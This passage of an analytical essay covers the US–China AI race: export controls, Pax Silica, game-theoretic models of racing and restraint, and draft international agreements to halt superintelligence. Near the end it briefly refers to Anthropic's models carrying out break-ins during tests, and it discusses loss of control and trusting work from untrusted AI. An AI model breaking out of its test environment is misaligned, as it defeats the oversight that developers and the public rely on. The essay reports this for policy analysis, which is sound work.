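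Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the bureau as saying that it wanted to prevent foreign actors from using American computing power to threaten US national security. This is racing in the sense that one party sets its policy by what its rival might achieve. But no American developer tests its models less because of this policy, and a larger American lead might leave room for more precautions. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should stay well ahead partly so that it could "cash in" some of its lead on safety work. By that argument, export controls would give American developers more time for precautions.

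The leader may not use its lead that way. In discussing Aschenbrenner's proposal, Rendall and colleagues object that the Trump administration has declared its intention to dominate AI but shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned with human aims. The controls are consistent with an AI race, but they are not evidence either way about whether anyone is cutting precautions.

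The United States has not consistently used export controls to stay ahead of China. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security made it easier to sell some advanced chips there. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for these sales. It caps shipments of a product to China and Macau at half the amount sold to customers for use in the United States, and sellers must show that production for China won't take factory capacity from American orders.

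Domestic politics also influenced the November rule. A scandal and a dispute between departments may explain its timing better than anything China had done in AI. The rule came days after Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive over his ties to a Chinese executive who had led Megaspeed, a company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. The Treasury Secretary had accused the Commerce Department of acting too late against Megaspeed. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) attributes the rule to the Treasury and the National Security Council, although Commerce issued it. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested Commerce may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said relations were very good.

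China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures in the same week. One strong option was to resume its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, since the ban's suspension was due to expire later that month. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* quotes the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero, who thinks China needs to stop a "spiral" of export controls. In *The Real Stakes of the AI Race*, Rhodium Group similarly expects a snowball effect, in which American attempts to throttle Chinese AI lead China to seek leverage elsewhere, possibly over Taiwan. Yet on 19 November Trump and Xi held a friendly summit and, by the Chinese account, promised more cooperation on AI. The two governments were responding to each other's moves on chips and minerals, but neither had done so by loosening a safety rule.

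The day before the chip rule came out, the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration. The declaration is part of Pax Silica, an American initiative on AI supply chains that began in December 2025. News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026) lists the partners as Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. The signatories called protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure a shared endeavour. The text, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026), refers to "hostile actors" but names no country.

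The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* (2026) describes Pax Silica as a coalition to compete with China. At its launch, the State Department said the initiative was "not about isolating others", as LatestLY's *US Forms Pax Silica with Allies* (2025) records. China's foreign ministry disagreed, and its spokeswoman Mao Ning responded to the declaration by calling AI the common wealth of humanity and objecting to closed, exclusive blocs, according to Sky News Arabia's *درع دولي لتقنيات المستقبل.. ما هو "إعلان سان فرانسيسكو"؟*.

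The declaration commits its signatories to working groups, but not to any speed of development. One proposed group would deal with security and resilience, and another with "pro-innovation" policy. Signing the declaration also did not exempt anybody from the controls. A day later, the United States required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore and the Emirates, both signatories, with exceptions for some American-linked or approved recipients.

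An earlier Pax Silica declaration is closer to what the models describe. In June 2026 nearly three dozen countries committed to policies that favour growth over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). If members of a coalition against a rival agree to regulate less, they may be giving up precautions to compete. The evidence would be clearer if one of them had then withdrawn a planned rule.

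American officials talk openly of a race. The 2025 AI Action Plan, quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, calls it "imperative that the United States and its allies win this race". When Trump dismissed calls for guardrails on AI in September 2026, he insisted that the United States was ahead of China and would stay ahead.

On his first day in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, defended the decision by pointing to R1, a strong new model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. According to Transformer, he said Biden's order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same".

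The dates don't support Sacks's account, though it closely matches the mechanism. DeepSeek released R1 on the day of the revocation, and Republicans had promised the repeal in their platform six months earlier, on the grounds that the order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. Trump revoked the order for other reasons, and the rival made the decision easier to defend afterwards. This is still the closest example of a government dropping a precaution because of a rival, but it is weaker evidence than Anthropic's change of policy.

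### Is China racing for AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, who warned about race talk with Cave in 2018, now argues that China is not in the race that the American government and American companies describe. In *The most dangerous fiction*, a 2026 book chapter, he concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted by Rendall and colleagues). *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reproduces a passage with the same argument, that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win and that the existing race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

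An article in Transformer by one of Ó hÉigeartaigh's co-authors sets out much of the evidence on China's approach to AI. China's most comprehensive plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, mentions neither AGI nor superintelligence and focuses on spreading AI applications through the economy. The Five-Year Plan published in March 2026 promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government has made no concerted attempt to pool the country's computing power, which, according to the article, a serious state project to build AGI would require.

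Public plans are weak evidence about a state's secret intentions, since a government that wanted to surprise its rival would not announce it in a Five-Year Plan. China's failure to centralise its computing power is better evidence, because doing so would be hard to hide. The United States hasn't centralised its computing power either, so by that test neither government is racing to AGI. This supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's view that the race is between companies.

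The evidence is mixed on whether Chinese companies are racing to build AGI. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all spoken of pursuing it, but the publication Transformer reports that their companies spend a fraction of what their American rivals do. Zhipu had raised around $2 billion in total, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Several prominent Chinese scientists also doubt that ever larger language models will lead to AGI and think that it needs a body that can act in the world.

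But low spending may reflect a lack of means. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, points out that it would make little sense for Chinese laboratories to put everything into computing power when they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. In that case American export controls are part of the reason China isn't racing, and China might start if it got more chips. This matters for an agreement because a state that doesn't want AGI would lose nothing by promising not to build it, while one that only lacks the means to race might sign and later change its mind.

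Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, takes the opposite view. He sees two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers, held back only by money and physical limits. Rendall and colleagues side with Ó hÉigeartaigh, but they also cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

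Some of this disagreement is about what the race is for. In 2017 China set a goal of becoming a world leader in AI by 2030, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution describes its developers as racing in efficiency, adoption and the use of AI in physical machines. If that counts, Ferguson is right that the superpowers are in a race. Ó hÉigeartaigh has the better case so far if "race" means only a competition to reach AGI first. Even the American side is divided. Sriram Krishnan, an adviser in Trump's White House, has called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction, and Sacks defines winning as a world that "runs on the American technology stack". Officials who define winning that way want to sell chips abroad, which may be why the export rules serve conflicting aims.

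Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction dangerous partly because it could come true. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology policy, heard a small sign of this at a meeting in Shanghai in the summer of 2025, just after the AI Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant said that the plan, which opens by declaring a race for global dominance, made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This single remark doesn't show that China dropped any rule as a result, but the participant was describing how a rival's words weakened the case for precautions in another country before anyone there had decided to race.

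## When self-interest alone leads to restraint

Advocates of an American race to superintelligence say that the United States must not let China build it first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply that anyone who believes this has good reason not to race. They adopt two of the advocates' assumptions, that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power, and that governments know this and care above all about their own survival. On these assumptions, a state that races risks being attacked by its rival, losing control of the superintelligence it builds, and losing its own form of government. If Katzke and Futerman are right, two states could hold back even if neither cared about the other or about humanity.

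### The argument that racing is self-defeating

The race could lead to war because superintelligence might undermine nuclear deterrence, which depends on each power being able to retaliate after an attack. A superintelligence that took this ability away from China or Russia would threaten their survival, so they would have as strong a motive to stop an American project as the United States has to start one. They might attack data centres or chip factories with cyberweapons or missiles and hope to keep the war limited.

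Katzke and Futerman see only three cases in which this danger would not arise. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then there would be no race. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely for something that needs enormous data centres. Or the rival might expect to win, in which case the race is close and nobody has a lead that leaves time for safety work. Rendall and colleagues worry that the race could lead to war less directly, by worsening existing tensions and making a crisis over Taiwan more likely to escalate.

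Still, a government would have to be very sure of the military advantage before it bombed a nuclear power's data centres. Katzke and Futerman assume that certainty. American officials disagree even about what winning the race would mean, and Chinese officials may be no more certain. A deliberate attack seems most plausible late in a race, when the advantage appears close.

Loss of control would hurt the winner of a race as well as the loser. A system that could defeat any army could defeat the army of the state that built it, so a more powerful system would do more damage if control were lost. Katzke and Futerman argue that loss of control is also more likely when the advantage at stake is decisive. An advantage is decisive only if rivals can't keep up, which probably requires capabilities to improve extremely fast. Methods that controlled a weaker system may then fail on a stronger one,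 leaving developers little time to find new ones. A race also pushes developers to move people and computing power from control research to capabilities. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely loss of control is.

*Against racing to AGI* rejects the argument, made by some people, that speed helps safety research. They argue that researchers need powerful systems to study, and that such systems may eventually do safety research themselves, so slower progress in AI would also slow progress in safety. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of systems. Much safety research also consists of testing whether a model is dangerous, which is of little use if the developer won't stop when a model fails. This answer seems right as long as the number of safety researchers doesn't rise with the speed of the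 race.

The third danger is that an American project to defend democracy against China could end democracy at home, even if the state keeps control of the superintelligence it builds. Whoever commanded the system would have the same advantage over the rest of the country as the country had over its rivals, which would make a coup much easier. Legislators and the public would also have little chance to set up checks, because a race requires haste and secrecy.

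I find this the weakest of the three reasons for restraint. Concentrated power would hurt citizens but not the people who hold it, some of whom would help decide whether to race. Katzke and Futerman themselves point to the power Xi Jinping has accumulated, and the prospect of more would hardly deter him.

### Whether winning brings a decisive advantage

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt the assumption that Katzke and Futerman grant for the sake of argument. AI may improve in many steps, none of which is decisive. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not one at level 29. Dominance would then require a large lead, which rivals could prevent by stealing the leader's models, training their own systems on its outputs, or sabotaging its data centres. Theft would be hard to stop, because AI companies generally rate a 2 or a 3 on a cybersecurity scale from 1 to 5, and only level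 5 would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state.

The main objection is that AI could improve itself, which might quickly turn a small lead into a huge one. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that such an "intelligence explosion" would also make AI harder to control, and that a state that can't control its AI has no advantage. Even a safe first AGI wouldn't end the danger, because a later and more powerful system might be misaligned or controlled by people who would misuse it.

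These doubts lower the expected benefit of winning the race, but they also weaken the Manhattan Trap argument. If the advantage isn't decisive, rivals have less reason to attack, and a system that escapes control can do less damage. A state might then race for ordinary economic and military gains and accept a moderate danger. Katzke and Futerman's argument does not apply to that state, as they acknowledge when they distinguish a race to superintelligence from the long-standing American policy of keeping a general lead in technology.

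### How much trust restraint needs

Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets a payoff of 10 if both restrain themselves and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. A state should then restrain itself if it thinks its rival is more than one-ninth likely to do the same. They infer that an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect.

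The result depends heavily on assigning a value of 0 to restraining alone, even though the paper assumes that a state regards being at an adversary's mercy as about the worst thing that can happen to it. If restraining alone were worth −20, a state would need to be 72% confident that its rival would also show restraint. It would still prefer joint restraint, but it would want much better ways to check that its rival was complying.

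They also describe a case in which the United States would build superintelligence despite the danger. It is close to building it and sees a 10% chance of losing control. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as loss of control. It therefore does better to build, unless its restraint would reduce the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to below 10%. The decision depends on how much each state's restraint affects the other.

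Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think that a state's decision to race makes its rivals much more likely to race, because it convinces them that they must. They don't say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless.

Their own payoff tables only partly support restraint. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, joint restraint 3, joint racing 2 and restraining alone 0. They then lower joint racing to 1 because of the risk of catastrophe, and racing alone to 3 because the advantage may not be decisive. Racing alone is now worth the same as joint restraint, but a state whose rival races still does better to race. With these numbers, a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back should race.

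But these payoffs subtract the risk of catastrophe only when both states race, although a state that races alone can also lose control of its AGI. Subtracting the risk there as well would bring the payoff for racing alone below 3 and produce an assurance game. Adding benefits that only cooperation brings, such as joint safety research, would also produce an assurance game.

### When AGI could arrive in any round

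The model by Abraham and colleagues shows how the size of the danger affects this trust. In the earlier example, with payoffs of 10 and 2, a one-in-four chance for a restrained country against an accelerating one, and a loss of c for both if either accelerates, the expected payoffs (North's first) are:

| | South restrains | South accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **North restrains** | 6, 6 | 4 − c, 8 − c |
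| **North accelerates** | 8 − c, 4 − c | 6 − c, 6 − c |

When c is above 2, joint restraint is an equilibrium, and it requires less trust as c grows. Based on the table, a country should restrain itself if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is above 2/c, which is two-thirds if c is 3 and one-tenth if c is 20. This supports Katzke and Futerman's claim that imperfect trust is enough when the danger is great, provided both countries see the danger.

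The table describes a single choice. In the repeated version, the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each round passes without AGI with probability p, and the countries then collect an interim return, for instance from ordinary uses of AI. Abraham and colleagues first suppose that each country picks one speed and keeps to it. Joint restraint is then an equilibrium if

(1 − p)/p × (gain − c) < C − F,

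where the gain is the 2 from accelerating alone, C is the interim return when both restrain themselves, and F is the return to a country that accelerates while its rival doesn't.

If C and F are equal, c must be above 2, as before. Now suppose AGI has a one-in-ten chance of arriving each round, so p = 0.9. If accelerating brings in an extra 0.5 per round, c must be above 6.5. If restraint brings in the extra 0.5, joint restraint is an equilibrium even if c is zero. The everyday returns can outweigh the prize because the countries expect to collect them many times before AGI arrives.

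Countries can also react to each other. Suppose both restrain themselves until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. Game theorists call this a grim trigger. If interim returns don't depend on speed, it keeps both countries restrained when

c > (1 − p) × gain.

At p = 0.9, c needs to be above only 0.2, because a country that breaks away accelerates alone for only one round, AGI will probably not arrive in that round, and the country then faces a full race and its dangers. At p = 0.4, c would have to be above 1.2, because AGI would probably arrive before the other country could react. A round is in effect the detection lag, the time a rival takes to notice a breach and respond.

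The grim trigger works less well if countries benefit from racing before AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues find that when AGI is far off, restraint depends almost entirely on whether the countries earn more per round when both hold back than when both race. Holding back might earn them more if hasty development caused accidents and the public turned against AI. But if faster progress means better products, both countries earn more by racing in every round until AGI arrives, so a long wait makes restraint harder.

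### Why a laggard may race while the leader pauses

The two countries in that model are equally capable. Edward Roussel and colleagues, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let one state be ahead. Their model has four variables:

- the capability gap, which is how far the leader is ahead
- W, the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (a safe defeat is as good as a safe win) to 1 (a safe defeat is worth nothing)
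- C, the cost of an uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a safe win worth 1
- σ, technological uncertainty, which makes the outcome of the race less predictable.

C can be greater than 1, so a disaster can be much worse than losing to a rival. In the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, a disaster is no worse than losing when enmity is at its maximum.

Each state either pauses, which is perfectly safe, or races, which is faster but carries a 15% risk of losing control if it wins. The 15% is a judgement based on surveys. Median forecasts of human extinction from AI are around 5%, but in surveys of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome about that bad. These forecasts are about AI in general, not specifically about AI built by a state that is racing.

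For two equally capable states, the formulas in the paper's appendix give these cutoffs for C:

| W | σ | Both race if C is below | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two cutoffs, the states are in an assurance game. Roussel and colleagues call this region "Trust", the region where both states race "Preemption", and the region where both pause "Safe Harmony". Restraint is easier if the winner gains less or if the race is harder to predict.

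The lower cutoff also depends on the assumed risk. In the first row, it would rise from 1.6 to 2.9 if the risk were 5% instead of 15%, and fall to 0.6 if the risk were 30%.

A fourth region, "Subversion", appears when one state is far enough ahead. With a gap of 0.2, W = 1 and σ = 0.1, both states race if C is below 1.4 and both pause if C is above 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the other state races.

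At C = 2, for example, the laggard has a 12% chance of winning if both pause. Racing raises that to 38%. Since a safe defeat is worth nothing to the laggard, it accepts the risk of disaster, and its expected payoff rises from 0.12 to 0.21. If the leader pauses, it still has a 62% chance of winning and an expected payoff of 0.51. If it raced too, its chance of winning would rise to 88%, but the risk of disaster would be 15% whoever won, and its expected payoff would fall to 0.45. So the leader pauses even though it knows the laggard is racing. The overall chance of disaster is then about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced.

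The leader would get 0.88 if the laggard paused as well. It could therefore give the laggard more than the 0.09 it would lose by pausing and still be much better off. The model doesn't include such transfers, but judging by its numbers, a leader that wants restraint should offer to share the gains.

A state that pauses in this model gives up less than it would under a real moratorium, because it can still win. If both states pause, one of them builds a safe superintelligence and gets the prize, so the formulas compare hasty development with careful development. Under an actual ban nobody would get the prize, so the danger would have to be greater for both states to accept it. Roussel and colleagues call σ "technological uncertainty" and describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. The label is misleading, because somebody always builds superintelligence in their formulas.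 A higher σ only makes luck matter more, as lower decisiveness does in the model by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager.

Roussel and colleagues believe that governments increasingly fear loss of control, which would move them towards the regions with restraint. Their evidence includes open letters by scientists, opinion polls and President Biden's executive order on AI. But that order was revoked, which suggests that a government's concern can also fade. The paper is a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

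### When two firms pace each other

Developers can also slow down without stopping, by pacing capability growth to match the speed at which safety work advances. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), who also wrote *Racing to Ruin*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would do this without government involvement. They were responding to a call by Anthropic's chief executive to pace frontier AI development.

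In their model, each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. Each sees how capable the other is. Safety work raises a capability threshold at a constant speed g, which is below 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face a hazard, a chance per year of a disaster that would end their profits for good. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms' profits rise when both advance.

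In an example with g = 0.5, α = 0.5 and β = 0.3 a year, two firms are level with each other and with the threshold, and the hazard above the threshold is constant. If both firms race, their profits grow by α − β, or 20% a year, until a disaster happens. If both pace, their profits grow by 10% a year with no risk of disaster. Racing adds (1 − g)(α − β), or 10 percentage points, to annual growth, so both firms do better by jointly pacing if the hazard is above 10% a year. If the firms discount future profits at 30% a year, joint pacing is worth five times their current annual profit. Racing is worth the same at a hazard of 10% a year, but only four times current annual profit at 15%.

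Pacing can be better for both firms without being an equilibrium, as the prisoner's dilemma shows. Fudenberg and Koh prove that in their model pacing becomes an equilibrium at the same 10% hazard. If one firm starts racing, its rival immediately does too, so the first firm gets the payoff from joint racing, which is no higher than the payoff from pacing. Below 10%, no threat can keep the firms pacing for good, because a firm that races gets at least the joint-racing payoff whatever its rival does, and at such a low hazard that is more than it would get from pacing.

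Racing remains an equilibrium until the hazard passes a higher cutoff, (1 − g)α, which is 25% a year in this example. A firm that slows down alone gives up growth at the rate α, but if its rival slows down too, the rate is only α − β because the rival's restraint offsets part of the loss. When the hazard is between 10% and 25% a year, the firms may pace or race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

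Fudenberg and Koh work through one such case with different numbers. If a firm that is slightly ahead slowed down while its rival kept racing, it would earn about 1.5% less than if it had raced from the start. It therefore doesn't slow down, although both firms would gain from pacing.

Above the higher cutoff, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to race in every situation, because the danger in this model depends on the most capable system, and a firm that is ahead can remove that danger for a while by slowing down. By contrast, joint racing is always an equilibrium in the model by Abraham and colleagues, because a country that slows down alone avoids none of the danger.

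The firms restrain themselves only at hazard levels the public would find appalling. At 9% a year, just below the lower cutoff, both race, and the chance of a disaster within ten years is 59%. They accept this risk because they count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would pace more readily if they also counted the damage to others. Nobody has measured α, β or g for real AI companies, so the 10% and 25% cutoffs are illustrations of the mechanism, not predictions.

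The decision to pause also depends on how far the firms have already gone past the threshold. Existing systems remain dangerous during a pause, so firms that wait for safety to catch up give up growth and still face risk. With a discount rate of 30% and a hazard of 15%, two evenly matched firms would wait only if safety needed less than about a year to catch up. Even at a hazard of 25%, they would wait no longer than about two years. Companies that plan to slow down once their systems become dangerous may therefore find that slowing down is no longer in their interest.

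If one firm is ahead, pacing requires it to let the other catch up. The follower races until the two are level, and the leader waits at the threshold or pauses above it. A real company might find this hard to accept, especially if its investors expect it to stay in front.

Faster safety work makes pacing easier. Raising g from 0.5 to 0.8 would lower the cutoffs to 4% and 10%, because racing would add less growth. But safety work that reduces the hazard above the threshold makes racing more attractive, much as in the model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe.

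### Why hidden models make pacing harder

So far, each firm has seen the other's progress immediately. In practice, companies develop and use AI models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. The rival learns of the capability only at deployment, which is also when the capability begins to bring in profits and create danger.

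A firm that secretly stops pacing can race for the whole lag before its rival notices, which gives it a lead of (1 − g) times the lag. If pacing means developing at half speed (g = 0.5) and the lag is one year, the lead equals half a year of development at full speed. The rival then races too, but both firms have the same top speed, so the cheater keeps its lead until a disaster ends the game. A firm therefore gains more by cheating when the lag is longer.

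With the same numbers as before and a discount rate of 30%, the formula gives the longest lag at which pacing is still an equilibrium:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| 10% | none |
| 11% | 4 months |
| 12% | 8 months |
| 15% | 1 year 10 months |
| 20% | 4 years 7 months |
| 25% or more | any |

Secrecy matters most when the hazard is just high enough to make firms pace themselves, because a few months of hidden progress are then enough to end the pacing. If the hazard is very high, a firm paces itself even if it cannot see what its rival is doing, because a lead isn't worth the danger.

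The teams in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman were safer when they knew less, but they chose only once and could not react to each other. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm paces itself because it expects the other to respond if it stops doing so, and the other can respond only to what it sees. A firm can therefore gain by letting others see its unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies, for example from METR, which tests frontier models.

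The break-ins by Anthropic's models during tests show that it is too optimistic to assume hidden models are harmless until deployment. If they are dangerous before then, a firm that races in secret faces the danger before it earns anything, which makes cheating less attractive. But its rival also bears part of the risk, without knowing about it or being able to respond.

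## The agreements proposed and the commitments made so far

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms pace each other without signing an agreement. Researchers and campaigners who doubt that real developers will do this in time have called for formal agreements, some very strict. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence worldwide, for decades if necessary.

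Companies and governments have agreed to much less. None of the commitments in the table below imposes an external limit on how capable a model a developer may train. The Seoul commitments of 2024 come closest. The companies that signed them promised not to develop a model if they couldn't make it safe enough, but each company decides what counts as safe enough.

| | Parties | Restriction | Threshold | Checks | After a breach |
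|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal: draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | All states that join, led by the US and China | Large training runs, some AI research, unmonitored chips | Ban above 10²⁴ operations, approval needed above 10²² | Chip tracking, inspectors, interviews, intelligence agencies | Diplomacy, sanctions, then disruption of the project |
| Proposal: Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Everyone | Developing superintelligence | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
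| Pledge: Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Companies that signed | Models whose risks remain intolerable | Each company sets its own | Mostly the companies' own reports | No legal penalty |
| Pledge: White House Accord, September 2026 | Six US companies | No agreed cap on capability; companies must set up internal controls | Minimum internal standards due by 31 January 2027 | Outside auditor, board committee | No legal penalty |
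| Channel: US–China incident channel, September 2026 | Both governments | None | Not announced | Not announced | Not announced |
| Understanding: Shenzhen, November 2026 | Both governments, by the US account | Autonomous AI in major military actions | "Major" not defined | Not announced | Not announced |

The existing binding rules on AI come from individual governments or blocs. The American chip rule of November 2026 limits what foreign customers can use but doesn't restrict what American developers can build. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations but doesn't forbid them to train such models.

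### A halt led by the United States and China

Aaron Scher and his colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for about two decades. They think developers are not on track to make superintelligence safe before building it, and that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify a halt. They expect some people to support a halt for other reasons, such as fear of mass unemployment or of a war over AI.

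Under the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council. Other states with influence over AI development could join the council later, but it would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. Any state could join the coalition. Each member would forbid work towards superintelligence on its territory, so its companies would have to comply under national law.

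The draft is modeled largely on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has limited the spread of nuclear weapons since 1970, but its obligations go further. Under Article I of that treaty, nuclear powers promise not to help other states get the bomb. Members of the AI coalition would also have to help stop states outside it from building superintelligence, or at least not get in the way. Scher and colleagues include this duty because they think one superintelligence anywhere could kill everyone, whereas the nuclear treaty survived when India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired the bomb.

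The draft limits training by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It bans training above 10²⁴ operations. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs approval and must accept monitoring. Below 10²², anyone may train a model without permission.

These limits are low. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10²⁴, and anyone could download either in 2025. The draft would let people keep using such models but forbid companies from training new ones of that size. Scher and colleagues chose cautious numbers because nobody knows at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and they call them guesses that negotiators should revise.

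The draft would also bar anyone from keeping a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored facilities. This hardware limit fits the training limits fairly well, though a cheater with one small cluster could easily exceed the lower training threshold. At half their rated 8-bit speed, 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations, the lower threshold, and about two years to perform 10²⁴, the upper one.

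Limits on computing power alone would not be enough, because researchers keep finding ways to get more out of each operation. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a training run at the 10²⁴ limit would achieve what takes 10²⁶ operations today. To keep the same protection, the coalition would have to reduce the 16-chip limit to a single chip after about two and a half years. Eventually it would have to monitor home computers, and Scher and colleagues think that would be wrong even if it were possible.

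Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about 7, as much as nearly two years of average progress would. A completely different method might need so little computing power that the limits would not cover it.

The draft therefore restricts research as well. States would stop work on algorithms that make general AI more capable, along with any research that would make the treaty harder to verify. They would still allow narrow applications such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research and say it is normally a bad idea, but they see no other way to stop progress. If their estimate of that progress is roughly right, a long halt probably couldn't work without such restrictions. Limits on computing power alone might be enough for a halt of a year or two.

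To check compliance, members would have to find existing chips through sales records, compulsory reports, electricity consumption and intelligence agencies, and track new chips from the factory. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to large data centres, at least until engineers could build reliable monitors into the chips. Checks on research would depend on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think these checks are feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the forbidden work. The United States and China could each run their own checks, since neither would trust the other.

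If a state broke the rules, the others would first use a process for settling disputes. They could then apply diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions, and finally disrupt the offending project by other means, which could presumably include sabotage.

The halt has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting it when safety researchers have had years of success, experts agree that their methods work, and governments can prevent misuse. A cautious international project could then build superintelligence under supervision.

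### Objections to the draft treaty

No major government currently wants this treaty. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that, as of mid-2025, neither the United States nor China was worried enough to stop, but they expect leaders to act once they understand the danger. In the meantime, Scher and colleagues propose moving in stages, starting with openness and confidence-building measures, as arms control usually has.

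The stages might suit China if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that it isn't trying to build AGI. The United States would give up more. Scher and colleagues list the loss of its technological lead among the drawbacks of their plan, and the current administration sees that lead as protection. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. A government with this view would sign only if it greatly feared losing control of AI.

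Another objection is that governments could let development continue and pause it later, when they know more. Scher and colleagues answer that nobody can reliably predict which model will be the first dangerous one. If developers have already trained it, governments must control how people use models as well as how companies train them, which requires far more intrusive checks. By then, more chips will also have spread, and states may have built secret data centres. Waiting may also make a pause harder to achieve because, in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms far past the point of danger have less reason to stop.

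Developments since November 2025 have strengthened this answer but may have weakened the draft. OpenAI has since classed GPT-6 Astra as a critical cyber risk. A ban on new training would not restrict a model that already exists, so a treaty signed now would probably need the controls on use that Scher and colleagues hoped to avoid.

Some researchers think a short pause would be enough, because AI could soon do the safety research itself. Scher and colleagues think this might work if developers were much more cautious than they are today, but they call it an irresponsible gamble. An early AGI may not be capable enough to solve the problem, and a more capable one would be more dangerous to build. Researchers would also have to trust the AGI's work, or find a way to get useful work from a system they didn't trust. Scher and colleagues say a five-year pause might reduce the risk a lot, but they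 want a longer one because nobody knows how hard the problem is, and because leaders could always end a long pause early.

The draft would give governments new powers to watch data centres and researchers, which an authoritarian government could abuse. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this risk but think the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict publication of some nuclear research.

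This argument is more convincing the closer superintelligence is. The monitoring would begin at once and might last for decades, but the concentration of power it is meant to prevent would come only if somebody built a superintelligence and controlled it. Someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away, or that many states would build it at about the same time, could reasonably refuse the bargain.

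The opposite complaint is that the draft is too lenient. Because existing chips would stay in use, a state that abandoned the treaty could start training quickly, possibly before anyone could stop it. If the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this to keep the benefits of today's AI, and rely on close monitoring instead.

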